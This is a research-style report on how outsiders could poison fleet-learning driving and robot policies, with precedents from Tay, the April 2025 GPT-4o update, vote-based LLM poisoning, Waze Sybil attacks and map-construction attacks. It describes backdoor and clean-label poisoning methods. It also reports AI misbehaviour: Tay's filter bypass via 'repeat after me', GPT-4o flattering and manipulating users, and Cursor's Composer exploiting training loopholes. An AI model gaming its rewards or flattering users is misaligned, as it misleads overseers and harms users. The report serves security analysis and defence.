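# Poisoning robot and vehicle fleet learning by manipulating real-world experience

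## How fleets learn from the field and how outsiders could mislead them

Fleet learning retrains one shared model on data that many deployed vehicles or robots upload, then sends the new version to all of them. The shared model, or fleet policy, turns sensor input into actions on every machine, such as steering and braking in a car or arm and gripper movements in a robot. Fleet learning is attractive because it captures rare events. A fleet of a million cars may record a mattress lying across a motorway every week, so every car can benefit from recordings of an event it may never encounter itself.

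The same loop may let outsiders influence what a fleet learns. Cars and robots record public roads, shops and other people's workplaces, and their makers do not control what happens there. Security researchers call it data poisoning when someone influences a model by planting or altering its training examples. It is an open question whether a person who controls only a stretch of street, or only their own vehicle or robot, could do this to a fleet. If so, the damage could spread further than any single stunt on the road, because every machine runs the same policy and would acquire the same fault.

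Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human actions. For each recorded moment, the training program computes the probability π(*a* | *o*) that the policy gives to the human's action *a*, given the camera images *o*. It then adjusts the policy to reduce −log π(*a* | *o*), which makes the human's action more probable next time. In *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, Tesla writes that the network in its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans".

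Reinforcement learning trains a policy without examples of the right action. After the policy acts, a sensor, a model or a person provides a signal of whether the attempt worked. This success signal supplies the reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Tesla also uses this method. Its release notes for FSD version 14.3, reprinted in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, attribute better handling of small animals to harder training examples and "adding rewards for better proactive safety".

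A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a kind of policy and can learn by either method. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as a request to restock a shelf, and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start from a network that has already learned from large collections of images and text, so the robot can recognise a carton before it has gripped one. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI* that new observations can change a working robot's next action without changing the model, which changes only when somebody trains it on a recording of them.

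### One recording on its way through Tesla's loop

Suppose a Tesla approaches roadworks where the old lane line is still visible beside the new one, and the driver follows the new line. Eight cameras record the scene, and by default the footage stays in the car. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* lists two kinds of camera recording that can leave the car. After a collision or an airbag deployment, the car automatically sends a Safety Event recording, which includes its identification number. A Fleet Learning recording requires the owner's consent, comes from the external cameras, lasts at most 30 seconds and is not linked to the owner or the vehicle. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* covers the same two kinds for its taxi service.

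Fleets do a great deal of driving, most of it of no use for training. Tesla counts about 25 billion miles of manual driving in North America in 2025 in cars with active safety features, and another 1.9 billion with FSD on its Hardware 4 computer. Cars therefore use an on-board test, or upload rule, to select which recordings to send back, and a staged scene that fails it never reaches training. In a patent, Tesla calls one form of this rule a "trigger classifier". Tesla says in its *Data Provision Disclosure* that a clip is several megabytes and that it collects such clips "only in limited scenarios".

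Shadow mode is one way to find useful clips. A model runs on live input without controlling the machine, and engineers compare its outputs with what actually happened. In a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International reported in February 2018, Tesla said that features "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls" and that the company compares them with how people actually drive. At the roadworks, a shadow model would have followed the old line, unlike the driver, and that difference would be a good reason to look at the clip. Engineers can also test a candidate model this way before letting it steer.

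Next the clip needs a label, the answer that the model should have given. For a network that finds lane lines, a person or another program traces the true line. For a policy that learns by imitation, the label is what the driver did. This matters for security because anyone who drives a car in the fleet creates labels. Developers also often train on takeovers, the moments when a driver or operator overrides the policy.

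Fleet data is then used for training. The release notes in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) attribute better behaviour at complicated traffic lights to "hard RL examples sourced from the Tesla fleet", where RL means reinforcement learning. For objects that hang or lean into the car's path, Tesla searched fleet data for infrequent events. An odd scene therefore probably has a better chance than an ordinary one of reaching training. This is sensible for road safety, but an odd scene that somebody staged could look much like what the engineers are searching for.

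The new model needs testing before release. Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision caused by FSD's performance. It also reports more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six cities, with a pass rate above 99%. Tesla compiled these figures to win approval, so they provide little information about how it checks each update. They also cover ordinary road features, such as roundabouts and crossings. A model that fails only near one particular object could pass every test unless that object happened to be on the route.

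A company can use a software release as a test. Tesla released FSD version 14.3 to its employees first, with a wider release to follow, according to Quartz's *Is Tesla's FSD v14.3 ready for a wider rollout this week*.

### A robot fleet that retrains within minutes

Robot makers can use field experience to update their models much faster. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the robot maker AgiBot in which 16 two-armed robots share one VLA and improve it while they work. Their tasks range from restocking grocery shelves to brewing tea.

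If a robot fumbles while reaching for a carton in an open cooler, a human operator may take over, and the system stores the corrective movements as ordinary training data. When the attempt ends, it receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The robot then uploads the whole episode. The designers aimed to deliver every episode to training at least once, so no upload rule filters out unusual ones. The training program can use an episode a median of 41 seconds after the robot produces it. After every 50 training steps, the system sends the updated policy to all 16 robots, with a median delay of 38 seconds, and each robot loads it between episodes.

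In Wang and colleagues' published algorithm, deployment directly follows training, with no test in between. Gao and colleagues hold that new weights need validation before release. However, the AgiBot team's work was a research run of four hours per method, and average success across the eight tasks reached 95%. A commercial service might well add checks. Two design choices would probably also reduce the effect of poisoned data, though the team made them for other reasons. About half of each training batch comes from 652.5 hours of older data, and the part of the policy that processes images and language stays frozen during online updates.

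A larger AgiBot experiment removed most of the human teaching. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) connected up to 96 robots to one policy. After an initial stage with expert demonstrations and corrections, operators only reset the workspace and marked each episode as a success or a failure. The policy learned to copy the robots' own successful movements. It was not trained to copy failed ones, but they still affected its training. The program took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of a failed episode, searched the successful episodes for similar moments (typically keeping the ten best matches), and trained the policy more often on those matches. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data.

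Under this design, an outsider who made robots fail repeatedly at the same step would change what the policy practises most, even though training never copies failed movements. The experiment did not set out to examine this effect, and whether it could do harm beyond wasting effort on one step is an open question. The operator who marks the outcomes has more direct influence, because those marks decide which movements the whole fleet will copy.

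### Four ways to misuse a lane line

In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) classify attacks on a car's vision by whether they target the data, the model or the input. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri classify them by stage of the system's life: data, training or inference (when the finished model is in use). Under either scheme, the same painted line can be used in quite different attacks.

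- **Evasion attack.** Somebody lays pale strips on a straight road, and the car's existing model detects a lane that bends left. The model stays as it was. Once a road crew removes the strips, the danger is over.
- **Data poisoning.** Somebody gets recordings into the training data in which a straight line carries the label "bends left". The next version then misreads some straight lines on roads that the attacker has never visited.
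- **Backdoor.** The planted recordings link the wrong steering to a cue, say a blue square beside the line. The next version keeps its lane everywhere except where a blue square is present. The square is the backdoor trigger.
- **Clean-label poison.** Every label is correct. The attacker puts blue squares only where the road really does bend left, drivers steer left as they should, and an inspector who checks the clips finds no error. The hope is that the model will connect the square itself with steering left, and do so one day on a straight road.

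Clean-label poisoning relies on a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without causing it. It suits an attacker who can arrange a scene on the street but has no access to the labels.

### Evasion on the road and in simulation

Evasion has the longer experimental record on driving systems. Gupta and Passerone describe an older case in which Sato and colleagues attacked automated lane centring, which keeps many partly automated cars in the middle of their lane. They used a patch designed to look like ordinary dirt and wear on the road. The lane detector placed the lane too far to the left, and the steering followed. Later work targets other parts of the vision system. AdvRoad, for example, is a poster that blends into the road surface and makes detectors report an object that isn't there. Its inventors validated it in physical tests.

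One experiment shows how hard it can be to change a whole car's behavior. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put it on pedestrians' T-shirts in CARLA, a driving simulator. Without access to the driving agent's internal model, they computed the pattern on a substitute model, using 1,517 simulated street images. A single pedestrian wearing the flower never stopped the car in ten runs. Two pedestrians standing still, each wearing half of the flower, also failed to stop it. When the two walked at roughly the car's speed, the car came to a full stop in up to half of the runs.

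The reason is that the rest of the driving software combines evidence over time, so a detector's brief mistake often disappears before it affects braking. The walking pair succeeded because they stayed in view. These tests took place in simulation, in clear noon light, and a real street would add other difficulties.

### Why a scene that fools the car may strengthen the next one

A poisoned recording does not face that hurdle, since it need not fool the car that records it. It faces a different one.

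In the pale strips example, a car drifts left, the driver pulls it back, and the clip reaches the manufacturer. Somebody labels the true lane, or the driver's correction serves as the label. The next model then trains on a picture of the strips paired with the right answer, so the attack has produced training data that helps counter it. One clip may not be enough to fix the weakness, but it helps, and the more often the trick works on the road, the more such clips the fleet can collect.

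Poisoned data has to do harm even after it has been labelled correctly. It can do so because a label records what to do but not why. In the blue-square example, "steer left" is the correct label for every planted clip, and training strengthens the model's reliance on any feature that helps predict that label, whether it is the bend or the square.

But the bend is also visible, and it predicts the steering in both the planted clips and millions of ordinary ones, so the model may not learn to rely on the square. An attacker would be more likely to succeed where the cue is easy to detect and the real reason for an action is hard to see, for example at night or when it lies just over the crest of a hill.

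Ordinary traffic also supplies counterexamples. Let *n* be the number of planted clips in which the cue goes with steering left, and *m* the number of other clips in which the cue appears and the car does something else. The share of clips with the cue in which the car steers left is then *n*/(*n* + *m*). For an object that appears nowhere else, *m* is zero and the share is 100%, however large the rest of the dataset is. For a traffic cone, *m* is so large that a few staged scenes leave the share close to zero. This pushes an attacker towards rare cues, which a human reviewer is also more likely to notice. The share measures only how consistent the link is in the data, and experiments are needed to show whether a network learns it.

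### Five levels of attacker control

Published attacks vary widely in what the attacker had to control, and many assume far more than access to a street. A researcher who implants a backdoor by editing the training set shows that the model can be backdoored, but not that a passer-by could do it. This report therefore sorts attacks into five levels according to what the attacker must control.

| Level | What the attacker controls | With the lane line | Who might have it |
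|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Objects, markings and behaviour in front of other people's machines | Puts blue squares at real bends | Pedestrian, other driver, shopper |
| Own device | The actions of one machine in the fleet, and perhaps its sensors or software | Steers left wherever a blue square stands | Car owner, robot operator |
| Labels | The answers or success marks attached to recordings | Marks a straight line as a bend | Labelling contractor, operator who scores attempts |
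| Dataset | Which recordings training includes, and their contents | Inserts or edits clips of the line | Data supplier, intruder in the data store |
| Training run | Code, rewards or model weights | Trains the fault in directly | Insider, supplier of a pretrained model |

Each level generally gives an attacker more power than the one before, though one person can hold several. For example, an AgiBot operator who both corrects a robot and marks whether it succeeded controls both a device and its labels. The second level includes driving one's own car strangely, which takes no technical skill, and feeding it false camera images, which requires breaking into it. Who can reach that level depends on the business model. Anyone who buys a car that uploads clips has it, but a passer-by near a company-run robotaxi can only manipulate the scene around it.

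An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their control over it. The T-shirt attack required control of only the scene, but Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues matched their training images to the simulated car's camera settings, which a stranger on a pavement might have to guess.

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which an outsider poisoned a deployed vehicle or robot fleet through staged scenes. An attack could have gone unnoticed, because a clean-label poison leaves no wrong label, Tesla says its Fleet Learning clips carry no link to the car that sent them, and a car that drifts once beside an odd object looks like a car making an ordinary mistake. It is equally possible that no one has seriously tried. An attacker who puts strips on the road gets a result the same afternoon, at a place of their choosing, while a poisoner has to wait for an upload,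 a training run and a release, usually with no way of telling whether the clip ever left the car.

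## Tay, the chatbot its users corrupted in 2016

There is no confirmed case of a poisoned vehicle or robot fleet, so the nearest precedents come from software that learned from the public in other ways. The best known is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Anyone could write to it, and it answered in public. It began posting racist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline after sixteen hours. Tay is now often cited as a warning about machines that learn from strangers, but it is still unclear how much it learned from them.

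### From launch to shutdown

Microsoft gave Tay the personality of an American woman aged 18 to 24. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) traces Tay's technology to XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with 20 million registered users, mainly on Chinese social networks. Both programs could store typical conversations, search them, and use them to rank possible answers to a new message. Tay also drew on public data and on material by a staff that included improvisational comedians, according to Microsoft's page about Tay, which The Washington Times (2016) quoted.

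According to a timeline on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), users of the anonymous forum 4chan started a thread about Tay at 11:00 on launch day. For almost six hours they tried to provoke it more or less at random, but the blogger thought this did not poison it. At about 16:50 somebody discovered that Tay would obey the command "repeat after me", and instructions appeared on 4chan five minutes later.

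BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reproduces an exchange in which a user tried to get Tay to make an anti-Semitic remark. When Tay declined to comment on such issues, the user switched to the repeating game. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for things like vulgarity, but the game evidently bypassed them. Another feature drew a circle around a face in a photograph and put a message over it, and users sent Tay pictures of Hitler.

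The journalist James Vincent, whom Mind Matters (2018) quotes, counted more than 96,000 tweets. Over sixteen hours that is about 100 a minute.

Microsoft's explanation changed. The company said in a statement that Fortune (2016) printed the next day, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." In an emailed statement it blamed users who had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, then apologised and wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", without saying what the vulnerability was. He added that the company had built filters and stress-tested the bot before release. A week after the shutdown, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing and soon withdrew it again.

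### Did Tay learn the abuse or only repeat it?

A chatbot can repeat a sentence on request without learning from it, so getting Tay to do this is closer to an evasion attack than to data poisoning. The repeated sentences would count as poison only if they later changed what Tay wrote to other people.

There is good evidence that Tay repeated what users typed. Vincent found that many of its nastiest tweets were simply copies. It is less clear whether Microsoft had built in this repeat function. BuzzFeed News treats it as one of Tay's games, while the blogger calls it an undocumented command.

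The evidence that Tay learned from users is weaker. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered, "It was made up." Neither reply repeats anything in the question. The Washington Times describes Tay as first echoing what people had told it and then learning to produce such statements in its own replies. BuzzFeed News asserts that Tay absorbed the abuse as part of its learning process.

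The trolls may have poisoned Tay. They did if Tay stored the day's conversations and drew on them when it answered other users. But the public data that Microsoft collected before launch may already have contained Holocaust denial, in which case the trolls only prompted Tay to repeat it. Tay may also have adapted within one conversation and carried nothing over to the next. Deciding between these explanations would require tracing a phrase from a troll's message to Tay's reply to an unconnected user. Neither BuzzFeed News nor Neff and Nagy do this, and Neff and Nagy state that explaining Tay's inner workings was not their goal.

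They do point out that functionally similar code had behaved well in China. So the users and the platform probably mattered a great deal, but that would be true whether Tay learned from its users or merely obeyed them.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that software which changes in response to its interactions is always vulnerable in this way, and that developers should expect it. This is sensible advice, but Tay is weak support for it if most of the damage came from a function that would have worked just as well in a program that never learned.

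### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a later case, public feedback certainly entered training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

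OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

These users voted for replies they liked, and agreeable replies are easy to like. The episode resembles clean-label poisoning in that none of the votes was false, but the users had no hostile aim.

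It is less clear how much of the change the votes caused. OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in an explanation reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its fuller account says, more cautiously, that several changes together seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the votes "likely" amplified the shift. Experiments make the votes a plausible cause. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* reports that optimising for users' approval reliably led to manipulation and extreme flattery, aimed at the users most vulnerable to them.

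In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what a hostile voter could do to small language models in a simulated training pipeline. The attacker could choose a question and vote on the answer, but could not write the answer. The attacker worded questions so that the model sometimes gave a false answer, then upvoted the false answers. The researchers report that hundreds of such interactions were enough to plant invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits, which then appeared in answers to other people's questions.

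Their clearest figures come from a test with a stronger attacker, who could place examples directly in the training set. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials, while its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. A single user of a popular service would supply far less than a tenth of the training examples, but how much that protects the service depends on whether the share or the absolute number of poisoned examples matters more.

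Under the five levels of control, a person who votes has some control over labels. A car owner who overrides the driving software has similar control, but a pedestrian has no vote.

### A coding model that retrains every five hours

The GPT-4o update was one of five major ones in about a year. By 2026 at least one company was retraining on its users' reactions several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, which Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, describes how the code editor company Cursor updates its programming model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions and turns their reactions into rewards, based for example on whether a user keeps an edit or sends an annoyed follow-up. It then adjusts the model, runs automated tests and releases the result if they show no serious regression. The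 cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

Nobody is known to have attacked Composer, and no hostile case of this kind from 2026 seems to be public. The model learned to exploit loopholes in its training on its own. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Because a discarded example could never bring a penalty, training favoured invalid commands on tasks where the model was likely to fail. Composer also drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed this drift by monitoring how often the model made edits.

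The first loophole is relevant to fleets because it came from a faulty rule about which data to keep, and an upload rule is also a rule of that kind. The parallel is closer for robots that learn from success signals than for cars that learn by imitation, which are not trained on a reward. If certain failed attempts are discarded, the robot might not be penalized for them.

### How far a fleet resembles a chatbot

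The comparison is weakest on the effort each contribution takes. A message to Tay took a few seconds to type, and a vote in ChatGPT takes one click, from anywhere in the world. A staged road scene requires somebody to be there with the props. If each scene took half an hour, 200 of them would take 100 hours, and the upload rule might then reject most of the recordings. Leaving an object beside a busy road takes less effort, because it can appear in many cars' recordings, although they would all show the same place. A car owner can also add odd manoeuvres to an ordinary commute. Even so, it would be hard to gather as many people on a street as Tay attracted in an afternoon.

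Some robots receive updates sooner than cars do, so an attacker can learn sooner what works. Tay visibly replied to every attempt, which let 4chan users spread a working trick within five minutes. Someone who stages a scene for a car has to wait for a release and gets no such feedback. AgiBot's 16 robots are much closer to Tay because they received new policies within minutes. An operator on that system might see within a single shift whether bad corrections were having an effect, though each episode would be one among many.

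Microsoft tested Tay before launch, but it is unclear how closely anyone watched its tweets afterwards. Miller and colleagues argue that human monitoring would have kept offensive tweets from the public and left the attackers unsure whether they had succeeded. At 100 tweets a minute and ten seconds per tweet, monitoring would have taken about 17 people reading at once, which Microsoft could surely have managed for a day. A carmaker has an easier job because it can examine a finished model before any customer drives with it.

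GPT-4o is a better example of how such a review can fail. The model did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no pre-release test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model based on the good results. A driving model with a backdoor could pass its tests too, and a first release to a few cars would not expose the backdoor unless one of them encountered the cue that triggers it. AgiBot's published algorithm offers even less protection because it includes no test before deployment.

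How visible the damage is depends on the attacker's goal. If a poisoned update made cars brake for shadows everywhere, thousands of drivers would notice, and the maker could probably withdraw it about as quickly as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The first sign of a backdoor might be a crash. Tay's attackers wanted an audience, and Twitter gave them one. People who interfere with robotaxis today also see the result immediately. A fleet poisoner would get no such reward for months, if ever, which should deter pranksters more than someone who wants to cause a collision.

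Microsoft's remedy would not work well for vehicles either. Tay's successor, Zo, broke off conversations about politics and religion, according to a retrospective in the AI Incident Database. This limits the harm regardless of what the model has learned. A car, however, has to respond to lane lines and traffic lights. It can slow down, stop or hand control to a driver, but only if something in the car detects that the policy is wrong.

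## False traffic and false maps, from Waze to maps built by vehicles

Navigation apps are a closer precedent than chatbots because their data comes from vehicles on real roads. Google Maps and Waze, which Google bought in 2013, both collect positions from their users' phones. Two research teams and one artist have fed these apps traffic that did not exist. Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020) call this road traffic poisoning in *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps*. The false positions change a live map, while poisoning a fleet changes a trained policy, but app operators and carmakers both have to decide how far to trust data from strangers.

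### How an app detects a traffic jam

A phone with the app open regularly reports its position. The server matches each position to a stretch of road and works out the phone's speed from the distance and time between reports. A phone that moves 100 metres in 45 seconds is travelling at 8 km/h. The server combines the speeds of all the phones on that stretch, and if the result is low for that road, the map shows the stretch in red. A kilometre takes one minute at 60 km/h and seven and a half minutes at 8 km/h, so the app may recommend a detour.

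In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues at the Technion in Haifa attacked Waze with Sybil devices, fake participants that make one person count as many. They ran the ordinary Waze app on simulated phones and gave it invented positions. Waze asked new users for an email address but did not check it, so a program could create the accounts.

Parked fake cars produced no jam, presumably because Waze treated them as drivers who had opened the app but not yet set off. Driving the fake cars slowly also failed at first, because everyone drives slowly on a campus. Slow driving worked after the same cars had driven faster, and the team concluded that Waze compares current speeds with earlier ones. Fifteen fake drivers were then enough to make the map show a jam moving at 8 km/h, and Waze replaced a three-minute route with a four-minute one. The jam stayed on the map for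 about 20 minutes after the fake cars stopped.

The team varied the fake drivers' timing and movements to make them look human, but the attack also worked without this disguise. They chose the campus because it was small and fairly closed off, though many real Waze users drove there. They did not try false road closures or changes to the map because they considered these too dangerous for real drivers.

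### A thousand fake cars in Texas

Wang, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran a larger study, *Ghost Riders*. A laptop could run only ten simulated phones, so they replaced the phones with short programs that sent Waze's server the same messages as the app. One server could run 1,000 of these fake cars on 2% of its processing power. The team made all 1,000 appear to drive slowly along a remote Texas highway in the middle of the night. A jam appeared on the map after five minutes and stayed for the rest of the hour-long test. All the fake cars used the same internet address, which Waze could have noticed.

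The team needed far fewer than a thousand fake cars. On an empty road, one slow fake car always produced a jam, and the team confirmed this on 18 more roads in five US states and British Columbia. One fake user could also report an accident that never happened. The report stayed on the map for about 30 minutes unless two real users in a row marked it as "not there". Google Maps also displayed the false accidents, after a two-minute delay, but not the false jams.

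The university's ethics board approved the study. The team worked on empty roads, mostly between two and five in the morning, and constantly scanned the area for real Waze users. They stopped two tests because somebody came near.

Busy roads are harder to attack, because real drivers report normal speeds. To find out how Waze combined conflicting reports, the team sent slow and fast fake cars past the same place together. The results fitted a formula that favours the majority. Let *L* be the number of cars in the larger group, *v* their speed, *S* the number in the smaller group, and *a* the plain average speed of all the cars. Waze's estimate was then

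(*L* × *v* + *S* × *a*) / (*L* + *S*).

Suppose three fake cars travel at 10 mph and one real driver at 65 mph. The plain average is about 24 mph, but the formula gives 13 mph, below the 40 mph at which Waze marked a highway as congested. With one fake car and three real ones, the formula gives 62 mph and the map shows no jam. The formula protects the map from a few odd reports, but anyone who can create a majority of the reports can control the speed it shows. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* first described a test in which three slow fake cars kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes, although two fast ones, standing in for honest drivers, passed every ten minutes.

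### What Waze changed

Wang and colleagues informed Waze, but most of the changes that followed addressed a different problem they had found, that fake cars could secretly track real users. By October 2015, the app sent positions only while somebody was driving and hid where trips began and ended. After press coverage in April 2016, Waze encoded the app's messages, but the researchers deciphered them within a day. Waze then required users to verify by text message before seeing identifying details of people nearby, which the researchers got past with a temporary phone number. Removing permanent identifiers worked better, making it very difficult to follow one person across several trips.

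None of these measures checks whether a phone is actually at the location it reports. Ben Sinai and colleagues had suggested comparing the reported position with the location of the mobile phone mast that carries the signal. An attacker would then need real phones near the target road and could no longer work from another country.

### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), the artist Simon Weckert carted 99 real phones through Berlin, each with its own SIM card and running Google Maps navigation. Empty streets turned from green to red on the map. Google responded with a joke and did not dispute the result.

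Weckert told a German newspaper that the jam disappeared whenever the cart stopped, and also when a single vehicle drove past at normal speed. With 99 phones at 5 km/h and one car at 50 km/h, the Waze formula would still give 5 km/h, so Google Maps must have combined the reports differently. It may have counted the tightly packed phones as very few vehicles or given the fast car extra weight.

A report of normal speed deserves more weight than a report of slow traffic. A slow phone is weak evidence of a jam because it could belong to a cyclist or to somebody looking for a parking space. But a car cannot drive at normal speed through a blocked street, so one honest driver can refute 99 false reports. The argument is weaker on a motorway, where one lane may queue for an exit while the others move freely. It also requires an honest driver to come by, which is why a single fake car was enough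 on the empty roads in Texas. A poisoner who chooses a rare cue has the same advantage, because there is little honest data to contradict the false data.

### Using physical meetings to find fake cars

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on fake cars never being physically near real ones. When two phones report positions within about 80 metres of each other, Waze's server would tell one to broadcast a Wi-Fi network under a random name, and the other would send back the name it picked up. A program on a distant computer cannot receive the broadcast, so a correct answer shows that the phones are close together. In tests with two cars at about 65 mph, this worked 98% of the time below 80 metres and less than 10% of the time above 140 metres.

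Each successful exchange adds a link between two devices, and repeated meetings strengthen it. Over months, the links form a graph of who has met whom. Real drivers become closely connected because they keep passing one another. An attacker can link fake cars to each other, but can only link them to real drivers by carrying a real phone around. The fake cars therefore form a cluster with few connections to everyone else.

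To find that cluster, an algorithm called SybilRank starts from a few devices that Waze already trusts, such as Wi-Fi access points in hotels. It scores each device by how likely a short random walk along the links is to reach it, adjusted for its number of links. Few walks cross into the fake cluster, so its members get low scores. Waze could then suspend the lowest-scoring accounts or give their reports less weight.

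The team measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen fake car ranks below a randomly chosen real user. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. With 10,000 simulated users and 1,000 fake cars that all depended on one real phone, the score stayed above 0.983, even after that phone made 50,000 links to real drivers. The attacker needed about 500 real phones to lower the score to 0.5. Smaller groups of fake cars were somewhat harder to detect, with a score of 0.90 for a group of 20.

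These results come from a simulation because the team had no suitable public record of how real drivers meet. New users start with no links and would look suspicious, so the team suggested giving them less weight until they had made a trip. A larger gap is that the method detects fake devices but not false reports from real ones. Weckert's 99 phones could have exchanged Wi-Fi names with every passing car. A car owner who deliberately drives strangely would also go undetected, since both the car and its meetings are genuine.

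### Maps that cars draw with their cameras

Self-driving cars often use high-definition maps, which show road edges, lane dividers and crossings to within centimetres. These maps are expensive to make and soon go out of date, so developers have turned to online map construction. A model on the car converts the camera images into an overhead map of the surrounding road, which the planning software uses to choose a path. Some companies also combine the maps from many cars into a shared one.

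*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that online map construction models tend to draw roads as symmetrical. At a fork where one edge bends away and the other continues straight, they may draw both edges straight. The team tested models on 100 asymmetrical scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Without any attack, the widely used model MapTR drew 31 of the scenes as symmetrical, and another model drew 60 that way.

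The attack pushes the model further towards this mistake. The team placed either a powerful torch or a printed board beside the road, near the start of the bend. One version of the attack aimed to remove the bend from the map, so that the car could not plan a route into the side road. The other made the bend appear too early, which could send the car into the kerb. The attacker changes only the scene, but needs access to the model to prepare the attack. To use the torch, the attacker had to be able to run the model on test images, and to use the board, they needed full access to its internals.

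*TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found that a single torch sometimes failed because the model could reconstruct the bend from the opposite edge of the road. It added a second light where this helped, and used near-infrared light, which people can barely see. Both studies tested MapTR on the same 100 recorded scenes, with simulated lights and boards.

| Attack | Scenes with an unreachable destination | Scenes with a planned path across the road edge |
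|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 10% |
| Printed board (Lou and colleagues) | 44% | 21% |
| One torch (Lou and colleagues) | 44% | 27% |
| One or two infrared lights (Hu and colleagues) | 55% | 30% |

Lou and colleagues also drove a test car through eight real scenes on closed roads. The torch made the bend disappear from the map in all eight scenes and the board did so in seven, though the model had already missed one bend without any attack. Making the bend appear early was harder. The torch did this in three scenes and the board in two. The team ran the model on recorded images and examined the resulting map, so the test did not show how a moving car would have reacted. Hu and colleagues' test had a similar limitation because their car's computer only recorded images. The car's cameras also had no infrared filter, and a filter would probably have weakened the attack considerably.

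Some misleading scenes need no lights or boards. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, used an image generator to search for shadows and wet patches that would confuse MapTR while leaving the road layout unchanged. With full access to the model, they removed 57.7% of the road edges it normally detected. A separate test added an average of 1.88 false edges per scene. Both tests used edited images. The team then copied two patterns by hand in chalk on a closed university road. One made a lane divider disappear from the map and the other added a false pedestrian crossing, but two drawings are too few to estimate a success rate.

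### Could a fooled car corrupt the shared map?

All three studies tested evasion attacks on a finished model. Lou and colleagues warn that a car could upload its faulty map and mislead every vehicle that uses the shared map, but they inferred this without testing uploading or merging. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), a survey, also lists false data from a group of vehicles as a security problem that map services need to detect, but it reports no case.

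Whether the attack would work probably depends on how long the object stays in place. If an attacker switches on a torch for one car, that car's map will differ from the other cars' maps, and a majority rule should discard it. A board left in place for a week is harder to filter out, because every passing car runs the same model and may make the same mistake. Honest cars would then supply the majority that the Waze attackers had to fake, and checking for Sybil devices would not help because there are none. However, cars with different cameras or models might produce conflicting maps, and a single car's observations might conflict once it has driven past the board.

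### Why a map is easier to correct than a policy

A wrong map entry has a location, so somebody can delete it or fresh data from the same place can overwrite it. Many reports also expire on their own, but false entries can still cause harm. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) describes how Google Maps wrongly showed Scotland's A9 as closed in September 2026, because of an error rather than an attack. The app sent two-way traffic onto a single-lane road, where some drivers had to reverse out. Users still reported problems days after Google said it had fixed the error.

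Expiry can also fail. Google Maps normally removes an incident report that nobody confirms, but McNeal (2026), in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*, found that a glitch had kept some reports up for hours or days. The people running the map could still see which entries were wrong.

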